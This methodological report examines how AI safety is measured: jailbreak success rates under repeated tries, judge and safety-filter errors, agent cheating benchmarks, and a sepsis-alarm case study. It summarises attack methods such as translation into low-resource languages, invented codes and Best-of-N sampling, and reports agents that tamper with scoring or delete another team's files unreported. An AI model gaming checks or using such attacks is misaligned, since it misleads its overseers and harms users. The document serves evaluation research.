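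Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unmodified, to that model 50 times each. Counting a request as a success if any of its 50 responses succeeded gave a rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 0.88 on this model, and most had scored below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. The 0.83 rate also depended on a temperature of 2.0, which makes responses unusually random.

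Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In their main test, Llama 2 7B gave one response to each of the 50 unmodified requests, and none succeeded under any of three judging methods. With 100 responses per request, 25 of the 50 succeeded at least once, according to a judge that looks for specific and convincing answers. An informal check by one author put the share at about 42%. A developer could truthfully have reported that the model complied with none of the 50 requests, even though someone who repeated them would have got answers to nearly half.

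These are small, old models, and current ones may resist repetition better. The arithmetic applies to any model whose responses vary, however, and Nguyen and colleagues draw a sensible recommendation from it: publish the share of goals reached as a function of the number of tries. A reader can then pick the number that fits the attacker they have in mind. (Estimating the failure probability of a single query is a separate problem, taken up under rare failures.)

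### Requests that break no rule

Two attack success rates meant to measure the same quantity can still mislead if the test measures it badly. Chu and colleagues designed their 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. In some categories, such as adult content, the models complied with 80% to 94% of the requests without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

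They then compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy. Complying with one would clearly have broken it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model that refused the one clear violation and answered everything else would have an attack success rate of 0.9, but it could have broken the policy anywhere from zero to seven times, depending on how OpenAI would rule on the borderline requests. Chu and colleagues had reported a rate above 0.80 in this category for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took it as a sign that attacks worked despite the company's ban, which the figure cannot show. Testers need to know how the policy applies to the borderline requests before they start.

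The success criterion can matter even more than the choice of requests. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the responses back. Across three models, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when success meant that a response contained no stock phrase of refusal, but in only four (2.7%) when success meant a specific and convincing answer. The attack ranked first of eight under the first criterion and last under the second. Of 50 Vicuna responses that the researchers inspected, 31 had merely translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps anyone carry it out. Even with a good criterion, a judge that errs more on one model's responses than on another's will distort the comparison, as it would distort AILuminate's grades.

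### Reporting the spread over settings

Most attacks have settings that the attacker can vary, and papers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that authors publish two more numbers:

Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

Union Coverage = share of requests on which at least one tested setting succeeds

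The first is 0 when all settings work equally well and approaches 1 when only one works. The second is the share of requests on which an attacker succeeds by trying every setting. Maple and colleagues computed both for an attack that teaches the model an invented code and then sends the request in it. They ran 100 requests under 36 settings.

| Model | Best rate | Mean rate | Variant Sensitivity Measure | Union Coverage |
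|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

For Mistral-7B, the best rate is five times the mean. For Llama-3.1-8B, some setting succeeded on 43% of the requests, although a headline figure of 17% would make the model look fairly robust.

Union Coverage is more useful to a defender, because attackers can switch settings when one stops working. In a second experiment, another model used one of three templates to write and refine attacks on Mistral-7B. The best template succeeded on 69% of requests, and the three together succeeded on 88%. If a developer had blocked only the best template, attacks would still have succeeded on at least 19 of the 100 requests.

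The Variant Sensitivity Measure depends heavily on which settings the testers include. In the Mistral-7B results for the code attack, six of the 36 settings have success rates between 49% and 81%, and most of the others are at or near zero. If only those six had been tested, the measure would have been 0.19 instead of 0.80. The best rate would have been the same, and Union Coverage would have been 95%. An author could therefore make an attack look reliable by leaving out settings where it fails, or fragile by adding more of them.

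Those six settings also leave all 26 letters unchanged, so they don't encode the request. The 81% may reflect Mistral-7B's weak resistance to plain requests more than the strength of the attack, and a baseline of unmodified requests would have shown whether it does. Union Coverage needs a baseline too, because it gives the attacker 36 responses per request. If responses vary from try to try, 36 responses under the single best setting might have succeeded as often.

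### One set of scenarios for many models

A tester who runs the same procedure on every model avoids many of these problems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, does this with 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Nobody attacks the model in this test, so its result is not an attack success rate, but readers also need to know what the testers counted and under which conditions.

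*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and filed no report.

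The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. It was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All 20 models faced the same scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private. With gaps this large, the models almost certainly behave differently on these tasks.

They do not measure how often an agent will cheat at work. Like AILuminate's overall grade, the average does not account for exposure or severity, and many of a company's tasks may offer no opportunity to cheat. An average of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario could see much more cheating than the average suggests.

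Small changes in instructions can shift such rates greatly. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra model to show its ability at chess, and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used one in none of five attempts. With only five runs, the true rate could be as high as 45%, but the drop is still too large to be explained by chance. The first 20 runs may not have been cheating at all, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them among its abilities.

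*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest set, but four models cheated more when told not to.

Agents may also behave differently in teams. In experiments with 20,111 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% also cheated. A rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be unreliable for a firm that runs them in teams.

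Cheating rates from different testers can also have different denominators. Kouremetis contrasts the new study, in which 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, with an earlier NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs. The models in the new study passed 41.5% of tasks on average and 26.1% without cheating, so successful cheats made up about 15% of all runs. That is about 50 times NIST's figure, but comparing 37.1% with 0.3% makes the gap look more than twice as large. NIST warns that its counts show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

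Definitions of cheating also vary. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Gray Swan's definition also covers reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, even if no rule forbids it.

Even a single tester can need to report attack success rate in several units, such as per attempt and per attacker. Gray Swan reports that 2.8% of attempts (157,308 of 5.7 million) succeeded in a public red-teaming competition it held in November 2026, while 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once. The second rate can be much higher because a participant may make hundreds of attempts.

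### A single success as proof

Red teaming can be useful without producing a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests that serve as an "existence proof", in which one success shows that a failure can happen. Such a test doesn't need a distribution of goals or a count of tries. Its result can refute a claim that a model never gives a certain kind of help, and it gives developers a concrete case to fix. A response that would materially help someone build a biological weapon may justify delaying a release, whether it took one try or 10,000 to produce.

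Showing that a model can fail still requires a success criterion, because a response that only looks harmful proves nothing. Testers also cannot rank models by the number of failures they find. A team that finds five failures in one model and one in another may have spent longer testing the first.

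## Automated judges and safety filters on unfamiliar text

Attack success rates and benchmark grades depend on an automated judge's verdicts. Companies use similar classifiers as safety filters, which block or flag unsafe prompts or outputs while a chatbot is in use. Developers usually test a judge or filter on one collection of texts and then apply it to another, so it can fail under distribution shift, like the models it assesses.

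### How a judge's errors change a failure rate

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe outputs it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe outputs it flags by mistake. If a system's true failure rate is α, the judge correctly flags TPR × α of all outputs and wrongly flags another FPR × (1 − α):

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer.

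| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

Judges' error rates can differ between the systems they evaluate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Anthropic's older Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this error with other models. Error rates may also depend on the type of attack. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a request, which can make a model ramble, and a judge may mistake the rambling for compliance.

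False positives distort measured failure rates most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If a system fails 0.1% of the time, its expected measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A perfectly safe system would have an expected measured rate of 1%. AILuminate's "Excellent" grade requires a measured rate below 0.1%, so even a perfectly safe system would usually miss it unless the judge wrongly flagged fewer than one safe response in 1,000.

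A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With each system's own error rates, the formula gives 50% for both A and B. But testers often know only how the judge performed on other data. If they used the average of the two systems' error rates (a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%), they would get 38.3% for A and 61.7% for B, which would widen a spurious gap from 14 points to about 23.

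Because the formula divides by TPR − FPR, it also magnifies small errors, and it is useless for a judge that does no better than chance. Rare failures are hard to measure even with the right data. If a tester finds ten false positives in 1,000 safe outputs, the judge's true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. If the judge then flags 1.1% of outputs, the true rate of unsafe outputs could be anywhere from zero to about 0.7%.

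### The coin-flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges on text that attacks produce. The researchers ran five attacks on four models with downloadable weights, using 100 harmful requests. People rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and outputs rated 3 or more counted as harmful.

The researchers compared the verdicts of four published judges with these ratings on a balanced subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark was right only 45% of the time on responses to plain requests from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

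Changing the threshold for flagging an output would not have helped much. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On Llama's outputs, the AUROC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

But these numbers describe hard cases. To save effort, the researchers had people label only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, along with any harmful outputs that StrongREJECT had missed. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs as harmful, which is 22%. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but this conflicts with its report that 1 was the most common rating and 5 the rarest. So StrongREJECT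 was wrong about 78% of these outputs.

A judge can be close to chance on hard cases and still look accurate overall. Suppose an attack produces 900 plain refusals and 100 hard cases, 22 of them harmful. A judge that is right on 99% of the refusals and 55% of the hard cases is 94.6% accurate overall. But it flags about 56 outputs, only 12 of them harmful, so the measured failure rate is 5.6% when the true rate is 2.2%.

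Attacks that make many tries benefit most from false positives, because a single flagged response counts as a success. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one when it judges 1,000 of them. One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards.

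Their correction multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. It removes false positives but ignores harmful outputs that the judge missed, so for system A above it would give 38% instead of 50%. A full correction adds the missed ones:

α = share flagged × precision + share not flagged × share of those that are harmful

For system A, this is 0.46 × 0.83 + 0.54 × 0.22 ≈ 0.50. Testers can estimate both terms without error rates from other data by having people label random samples of the test's flagged and unflagged outputs. The same check would suit the automated grader of medical answers discussed in a later section. The check needs many labels when failures are rare, because nearly all the unflagged outputs will be harmless. Even if people labeled 1,000 unflagged outputs and found none harmful, the upper bound on the share of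 unflagged outputs that are harmful would be 0.3%.

Using several judges is a limited safeguard because they can make the same mistakes. On some requests, the judges in the audit agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. One judge was right on 54% of outputs overall, but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, the two rates would be about the same.

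### Better results on two other sets

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) found much better agreement between judges and people. It tested six judges on two existing sets of human-labelled responses, of 400 and 330 items. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. The HarmBench classifier, which was close to guessing in the audit, matched them on 88.3% of the first set.

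The absence of refusals can't fully explain the audit's poor results, since Mu's second set also excludes them and has the same share of harmful responses (22%). But StrongREJECT had not preselected its items, and they all came from one model, GPT-4o mini. Mu also ran five of the six judging methods on a recent language model, while the audit used older classifiers. Together, the two studies suggest that testers can't assume a judge will be as accurate in one experiment as it was in another.

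Accuracy also overstates the judges' performance on the second set, where a judge that never flagged anything would be right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were harmful. The table below shows the error rates implied by Mu's published scores, and its last two columns give the formula's results for those rates.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Measured rate if 22% are harmful | Measured rate if 2% are harmful |
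|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92% | 3.9% | 23% | 5.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 75% | 11.7% | 26% | 12.9% |

Both judges' estimates are close to the true rate on the original set because their misses and false positives partly cancel out. If a developer made the model safer, so that only 2% of responses were harmful, even JADES's estimate would be nearly three times the true rate.

Both sets in this comparison are in English, and each comes from a project that designed one of the judges, though JADES also came first on the set its designers did not build. The second set covers only one model, so it cannot show whether a judge treats different models alike.

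### Filters on new prompts

Safety filters have a similar problem with unfamiliar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 prompts written for the study. The most accurate filter overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the filters' training data (contamination), but acknowledges that the results do not prove it.

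Part of the gap for some filters comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a filter that lets most things through will score better on the public set. Young's overall figures make it possible to separate this effect from a real loss of detection. The last column below gives ranges because Young does not report each filter's results on the ten harmless new prompts.

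| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts flagged, public | Harmful prompts flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains nearly all of its 26-point drop in accuracy. The change in mix explains almost none of Qwen3Guard's drop, which is also far larger than the margin of error of about eight points for the 145 new prompts.

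Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while many of the new ones also use a professional pretext, such as claiming to work for a supplier and asking how to get into its database. Some of the new prompts are hard even for a person to classify. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a security trainee might ask. But if the new prompts were simply harder, LlamaGuard and Granite Guardian should have caught fewer of them too.

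Qwen3Guard's advantage therefore seems specific to the public prompts or to prompts like them. The model may have memorised those prompts, or it may have learned their style without seeing them. A tester could distinguish the two by writing new prompts in the same open style. If Qwen3Guard also did badly on those, contamination would be the more likely explanation. In either case, a filter's score on public prompts may be a poor guide to how well it detects unpublished attacks.

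Young recommends judging filters mainly by how few points they lose between public and new prompts (the "generalisation gap"), but a filter can also have a small gap because it scored poorly on public prompts. IBM's larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B lost 38 points, compared with 6.5 for the smaller model in the table. It still scored within three points of the smaller model on new prompts and 29 points higher on public ones, so it is the better choice for most buyers.

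A filter's score can also depend on what happens when it gives no verdict. The smaller Granite model correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and explicitly allowed only 12.5%. For the rest, it gave no usable verdict, and in 11.1% of all cases it answered the prompt as a chatbot would. Blocking every prompt without a clear verdict would raise the share of harmful prompts stopped to 87.5%, but would also block more harmless ones.

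Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, reports a similar drop on a different task, labelling a model's written reasoning as safe or unsafe. One classifier's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases caught, fell from 0.834 on validation data to 0.448 on the test. The test texts covered more than 15 languages and averaged 424 characters, while the training texts were in a single language and typically ran to 8,000 characters or more. Of the four methods, the two that scored best in validation also scored best on the test, so the published table does not support Condrey's conclusion that better validation scores went with worse test scores. Validation ranked the methods roughly correctly but did not show how well they would perform on the test.

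### Thresholds that fail after a model update

A filter can also fail when the prompts stay the same and the underlying model changes. Some filters are small classifiers that run on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A company might set such a filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. When the developer updates the model, the activations change, and the same threshold may flag a different percentage.

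Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this in 18 comparisons that covered 16 updates to public models. They kept the filter and its threshold fixed. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by at least half in one, and changed less in the other seven. Two updates to the Mistral-7B model show how different the failures can be:

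| Update | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to chat version | 0.917 → 0.911 | 1.01% → 15.12% | 39.6% → 79.1% |
| Chat version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | Fell by about 95% | 73.8% → 36.5% |

On a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, the first update would raise the number wrongly flagged from about 10,000 to 151,000. After the second update, the filter would let through 64% of harmful prompts instead of 26%.

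AUROC barely changed in either case because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same while many harmless prompts cross the threshold. All 18 comparisons passed a set of criteria based on AUROC. A company that tracks AUROC alone could miss both a large increase in false alarms and the loss of half its filter's detections.

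The false alarms are easy to fix without new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the nine comparisons where they report this repair. However, the filter may then catch fewer harmful prompts than before. After the first update in the table, it caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the reset threshold, compared with 39.6% originally. A company needs labelled harmful prompts to detect such a drop.

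The size of the problem in ordinary use is less clear. Nine of the ten increases came from the ten comparisons that started with a base model. Most of those comparisons covered the model's conversion into a chat model, which is a bigger change than many routine updates. The researchers also presented prompts differently in the other eight comparisons, so the type of update may not be the only reason those showed fewer increases. Re-scoring a few thousand stored prompts is cheap, so a company should do it after every update anyway.

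### Confidence scores and missing labels

Many filters attach a probability to each verdict, and a company might send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. That works only if the probabilities are calibrated. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were correct:

calibration error = Σ (share of verdicts in group) × |average confidence − share correct|

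*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration error of 13 filters on seven datasets. Qwen3Guard-8B was the best at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones but eighth in calibration. Its calibration error averaged 0.138, or about 14 percentage points, and ranged from 0.032 on one dataset to 0.269 on another, so a company cannot rely on a calibration figure from someone else's data. A filter that Lek and colleagues designed themselves had the lowest average error, 0.088.

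A filter can have low calibration error and still be useless. If 30% of prompts are unsafe, a filter that calls every prompt safe with 70% confidence has no calibration error but catches no unsafe prompts. Averaging also hides confident errors, which reviewers will miss if they check only uncertain verdicts. Lek and colleagues therefore also count overconfident errors, meaning wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence.

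Measuring a safety filter's accuracy in use requires labels, but privacy rules may forbid staff to read users' prompts. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (*CorrectGuard*, 2026) tried to estimate, without new labels, whether a filter's verdicts were right. They gave a second model the prompt and the filter's verdict and asked whether the verdict was correct. The second model learned from public labelled datasets, and they tested it on each of 13 datasets after excluding that dataset from its training data or examples.

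The three filters studied were right on 58% to 69% of prompts, averaged over the datasets. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given ten worked examples, correctly assessed 84% of the weakest filter's verdicts, compared with 58% for someone who always trusted that filter. For Qwen3Guard, the best method was 11 points better on average than always trusting the filter, but it helped on only six of the 13 datasets. A company would not know in advance whether its users' prompts resembled those six.

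A verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe", so anyone who knows whether it is correct also knows the right label. GPT-5.4's 84% is therefore its accuracy as a safety classifier, and much of the gain comes from using a stronger model. Using one could still be valuable if it is too slow or expensive to check every prompt but can check a sample. Under stricter rules that hide the text from machines as well, Faulkner and colleagues gave a small classifier only a scrambled numerical representation of each prompt. The change in accuracy then ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of three points.

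They also used the estimates to decide which verdicts to keep. At the best settings, they could keep between 37.5% and 52.0% of a filter's verdicts with 15% of those wrong, which would leave about half or more of the traffic for some other check. The estimated probabilities were also less well calibrated on unfamiliar datasets, so adding them up would not give a reliable failure rate for the service. To correct that total, the company would need the second model's error rates on its users' prompts, which it cannot measure without labels.

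## A hospital sepsis alarm whose accuracy did not transfer

A hospital can usually check later whether an alarm was right, because the patient's record shows what happened next. Yet hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before the first independent test its authors knew of was published in 2021. A company that is not allowed to read its users' prompts has no comparable record for checking its safety filter.

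Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save the patient. The model uses the patient's record to compute a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets.

### From 0.76–0.83 to 0.63

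Epic's documentation for its sepsis prediction model gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using about 38,500 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 2,552 of these stays (7%) involved sepsis and that the AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

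At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range, the alarm had a sensitivity of 33% (the share of sepsis cases it flagged) and a specificity of 83% (the share of other stays it left alone). For 1,000 admissions, 70 of them with sepsis, those rates give these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alarm | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| All | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

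Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case of sepsis. Even the 23 cases caught overstate the alarm's benefit, because clinicians had already recognised most of these patients. The alarm flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed, or about five per 1,000 admissions. Staff would have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients to find each of them.

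*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic cited the same 183 patients in the model's defence. Epic also objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should precede real use and had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the alarm already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed more. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

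Much of the gap between the two figures probably comes from differences in what each side counted as sepsis and when. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted. The original model also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of this input among the likely reasons for the model's poor results.

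Epic's AUROC therefore measures how well the model predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, while the Michigan figure comes closer to measuring how well the model warns them beforehand. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another Michigan study, which found that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment.

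Performance also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. Nine of those sites came from a single study, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a hospital could not have relied on the average even if Epic had published the correct one. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

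### Net benefit

None of these figures tells a hospital whether to switch the alarm on. That depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary work-up, and a measure called net benefit takes this into account. Let p be the risk of sepsis at which a doctor is indifferent between acting and waiting. At that risk, the expected gain from acting equals the expected cost:

p × gain from treating a true case = (1 − p) × cost of a needless work-up

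A needless work-up therefore costs p/(1 − p) times what a caught case is worth. With TP true alarms and FP false alarms among n patients:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

A doctor who orders a work-up once the risk of sepsis reaches 5% accepts 19 needless work-ups to catch one case, and one who waits until 10% accepts nine. The table applies the formula to the 1,000 admissions above and compares the alarm with working up everyone or no one.

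| Risk at which staff would act | Follow the alarm | Work up everyone | Work up no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.005 | −0.033 | 0 |
| 15% | −0.005 | −0.094 | 0 |

The model's outputs are the same in all three rows, but the alarm is the best choice only in the middle row, where it is worth as much as catching five cases per 1,000 admissions with no false alarms. At 5%, staff would do better to check everyone, and at 15%, to ignore the alarm.

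Sepsis occurred in 47 of 819 patients without an alarm (5.7%) and 23 of 181 patients with one (12.7%). These two risks set the limits of the useful range, because an alarm can improve a decision only if staff would act at 12.7% but not at 5.7%. A cheap blood test might be worth doing at 5%, whereas a doctor might want a much higher risk before giving strong antibiotics. Many hospitals would find this alarm too weak to guide either decision.

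Net benefit can still overstate an alarm's value, because it counts every case the alarm flags as a gain, including those clinicians had already caught. If only the five or so patients whom clinicians had missed count as gains, the net benefit at 10% falls from 0.005 to about −0.013, assuming that every false alarm leads to a work-up. The formula also gives every missed case the same weight, whereas some researchers apply severity weights when they assess medical advice.

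### Why ranking, calibration and usefulness come apart

AUROC, calibration and net benefit can each change without the others. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients (its discrimination), calibration measures only whether its predicted risks are correct, and net benefit depends only on which patients fall above or below the threshold.

As with safety filters after a model update, the AUROC can stay the same while the scores shift. If a sepsis model began to predict half the true risk for every patient, staff who act at a predicted risk of 10% would act only when the true risk reached 20%. If the model instead erred only for very sick patients, predicting 40% when the true risk was 60%, its calibration would be worse, but staff who act at 10% would treat the same patients as before. A model can also get better at ranking patients whose risks are all far below the threshold, which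 raises its AUROC without changing anyone's care.

Two of the Michigan studies in Patel and colleagues' review show with real patients that a model's net benefit can change while its AUROC barely does. The original model had an AUROC of 0.63 in the first study and 0.62 in the second, and both used a threshold of 6. But 12% of flagged patients had sepsis in the first study and only 8% in the second, where sepsis was less common (4.9% of all patients, compared with 6.6%) and the researchers defined it differently. For staff who act at a risk of 10%, the net benefit was about 0.005 in the first study and −0.005 in the second, so the alarm was slightly useful in one and slightly harmful in the other.

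### Spring 2020

Within weeks, the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the number of alerts from the model in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the number in the third week after it. They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

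| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Part of the rise in the share could have happened without any fault in the model, because hospitals cancelled elective surgery and so had fewer relatively healthy patients. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would make the share 14%. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, came from additional alerts.

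Those alerts may have been false, or the remaining patients may have been sicker. The study did not test accuracy, so it cannot show which explanation is right. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so it is plausible that many of the alerts were correct.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. In their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be a concept shift, since a fever that once pointed to bacterial sepsis could now come from a virus. The account is first-hand, because one of them chaired the committee that decided to pause the alerts, but it includes no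 accuracy figures.

The decision was reasonable even without them. Staff have limited time in a crisis. Hospitals had also designed their responses to the alarm for bacterial sepsis, so a correct warning about a patient with COVID-19 could still have led to the wrong treatment.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of the criticisms. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, a more flexible kind of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

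Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. These values aren't directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because the new study also included emergency visits, many of them by patients at clearly low risk. On the same patients, however, the old version's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84, lower than the new version's at every site.

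The researchers set each site's threshold so that the alarm caught 60% of cases. The last column below shows the net benefit calculated from their results.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Encounters with sepsis | Flagged patients with sepsis | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% | 0.006 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% | 0.026 |
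| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% | 0.014 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% | 0.006 |

MetroHealth has the highest AUROC and Michigan the lowest, yet the alarm is worth about the same per patient at both. It is worth four times as much in Oregon, mainly because sepsis is more common there. The thresholds don't transfer either. Epic's recommended starting threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites.

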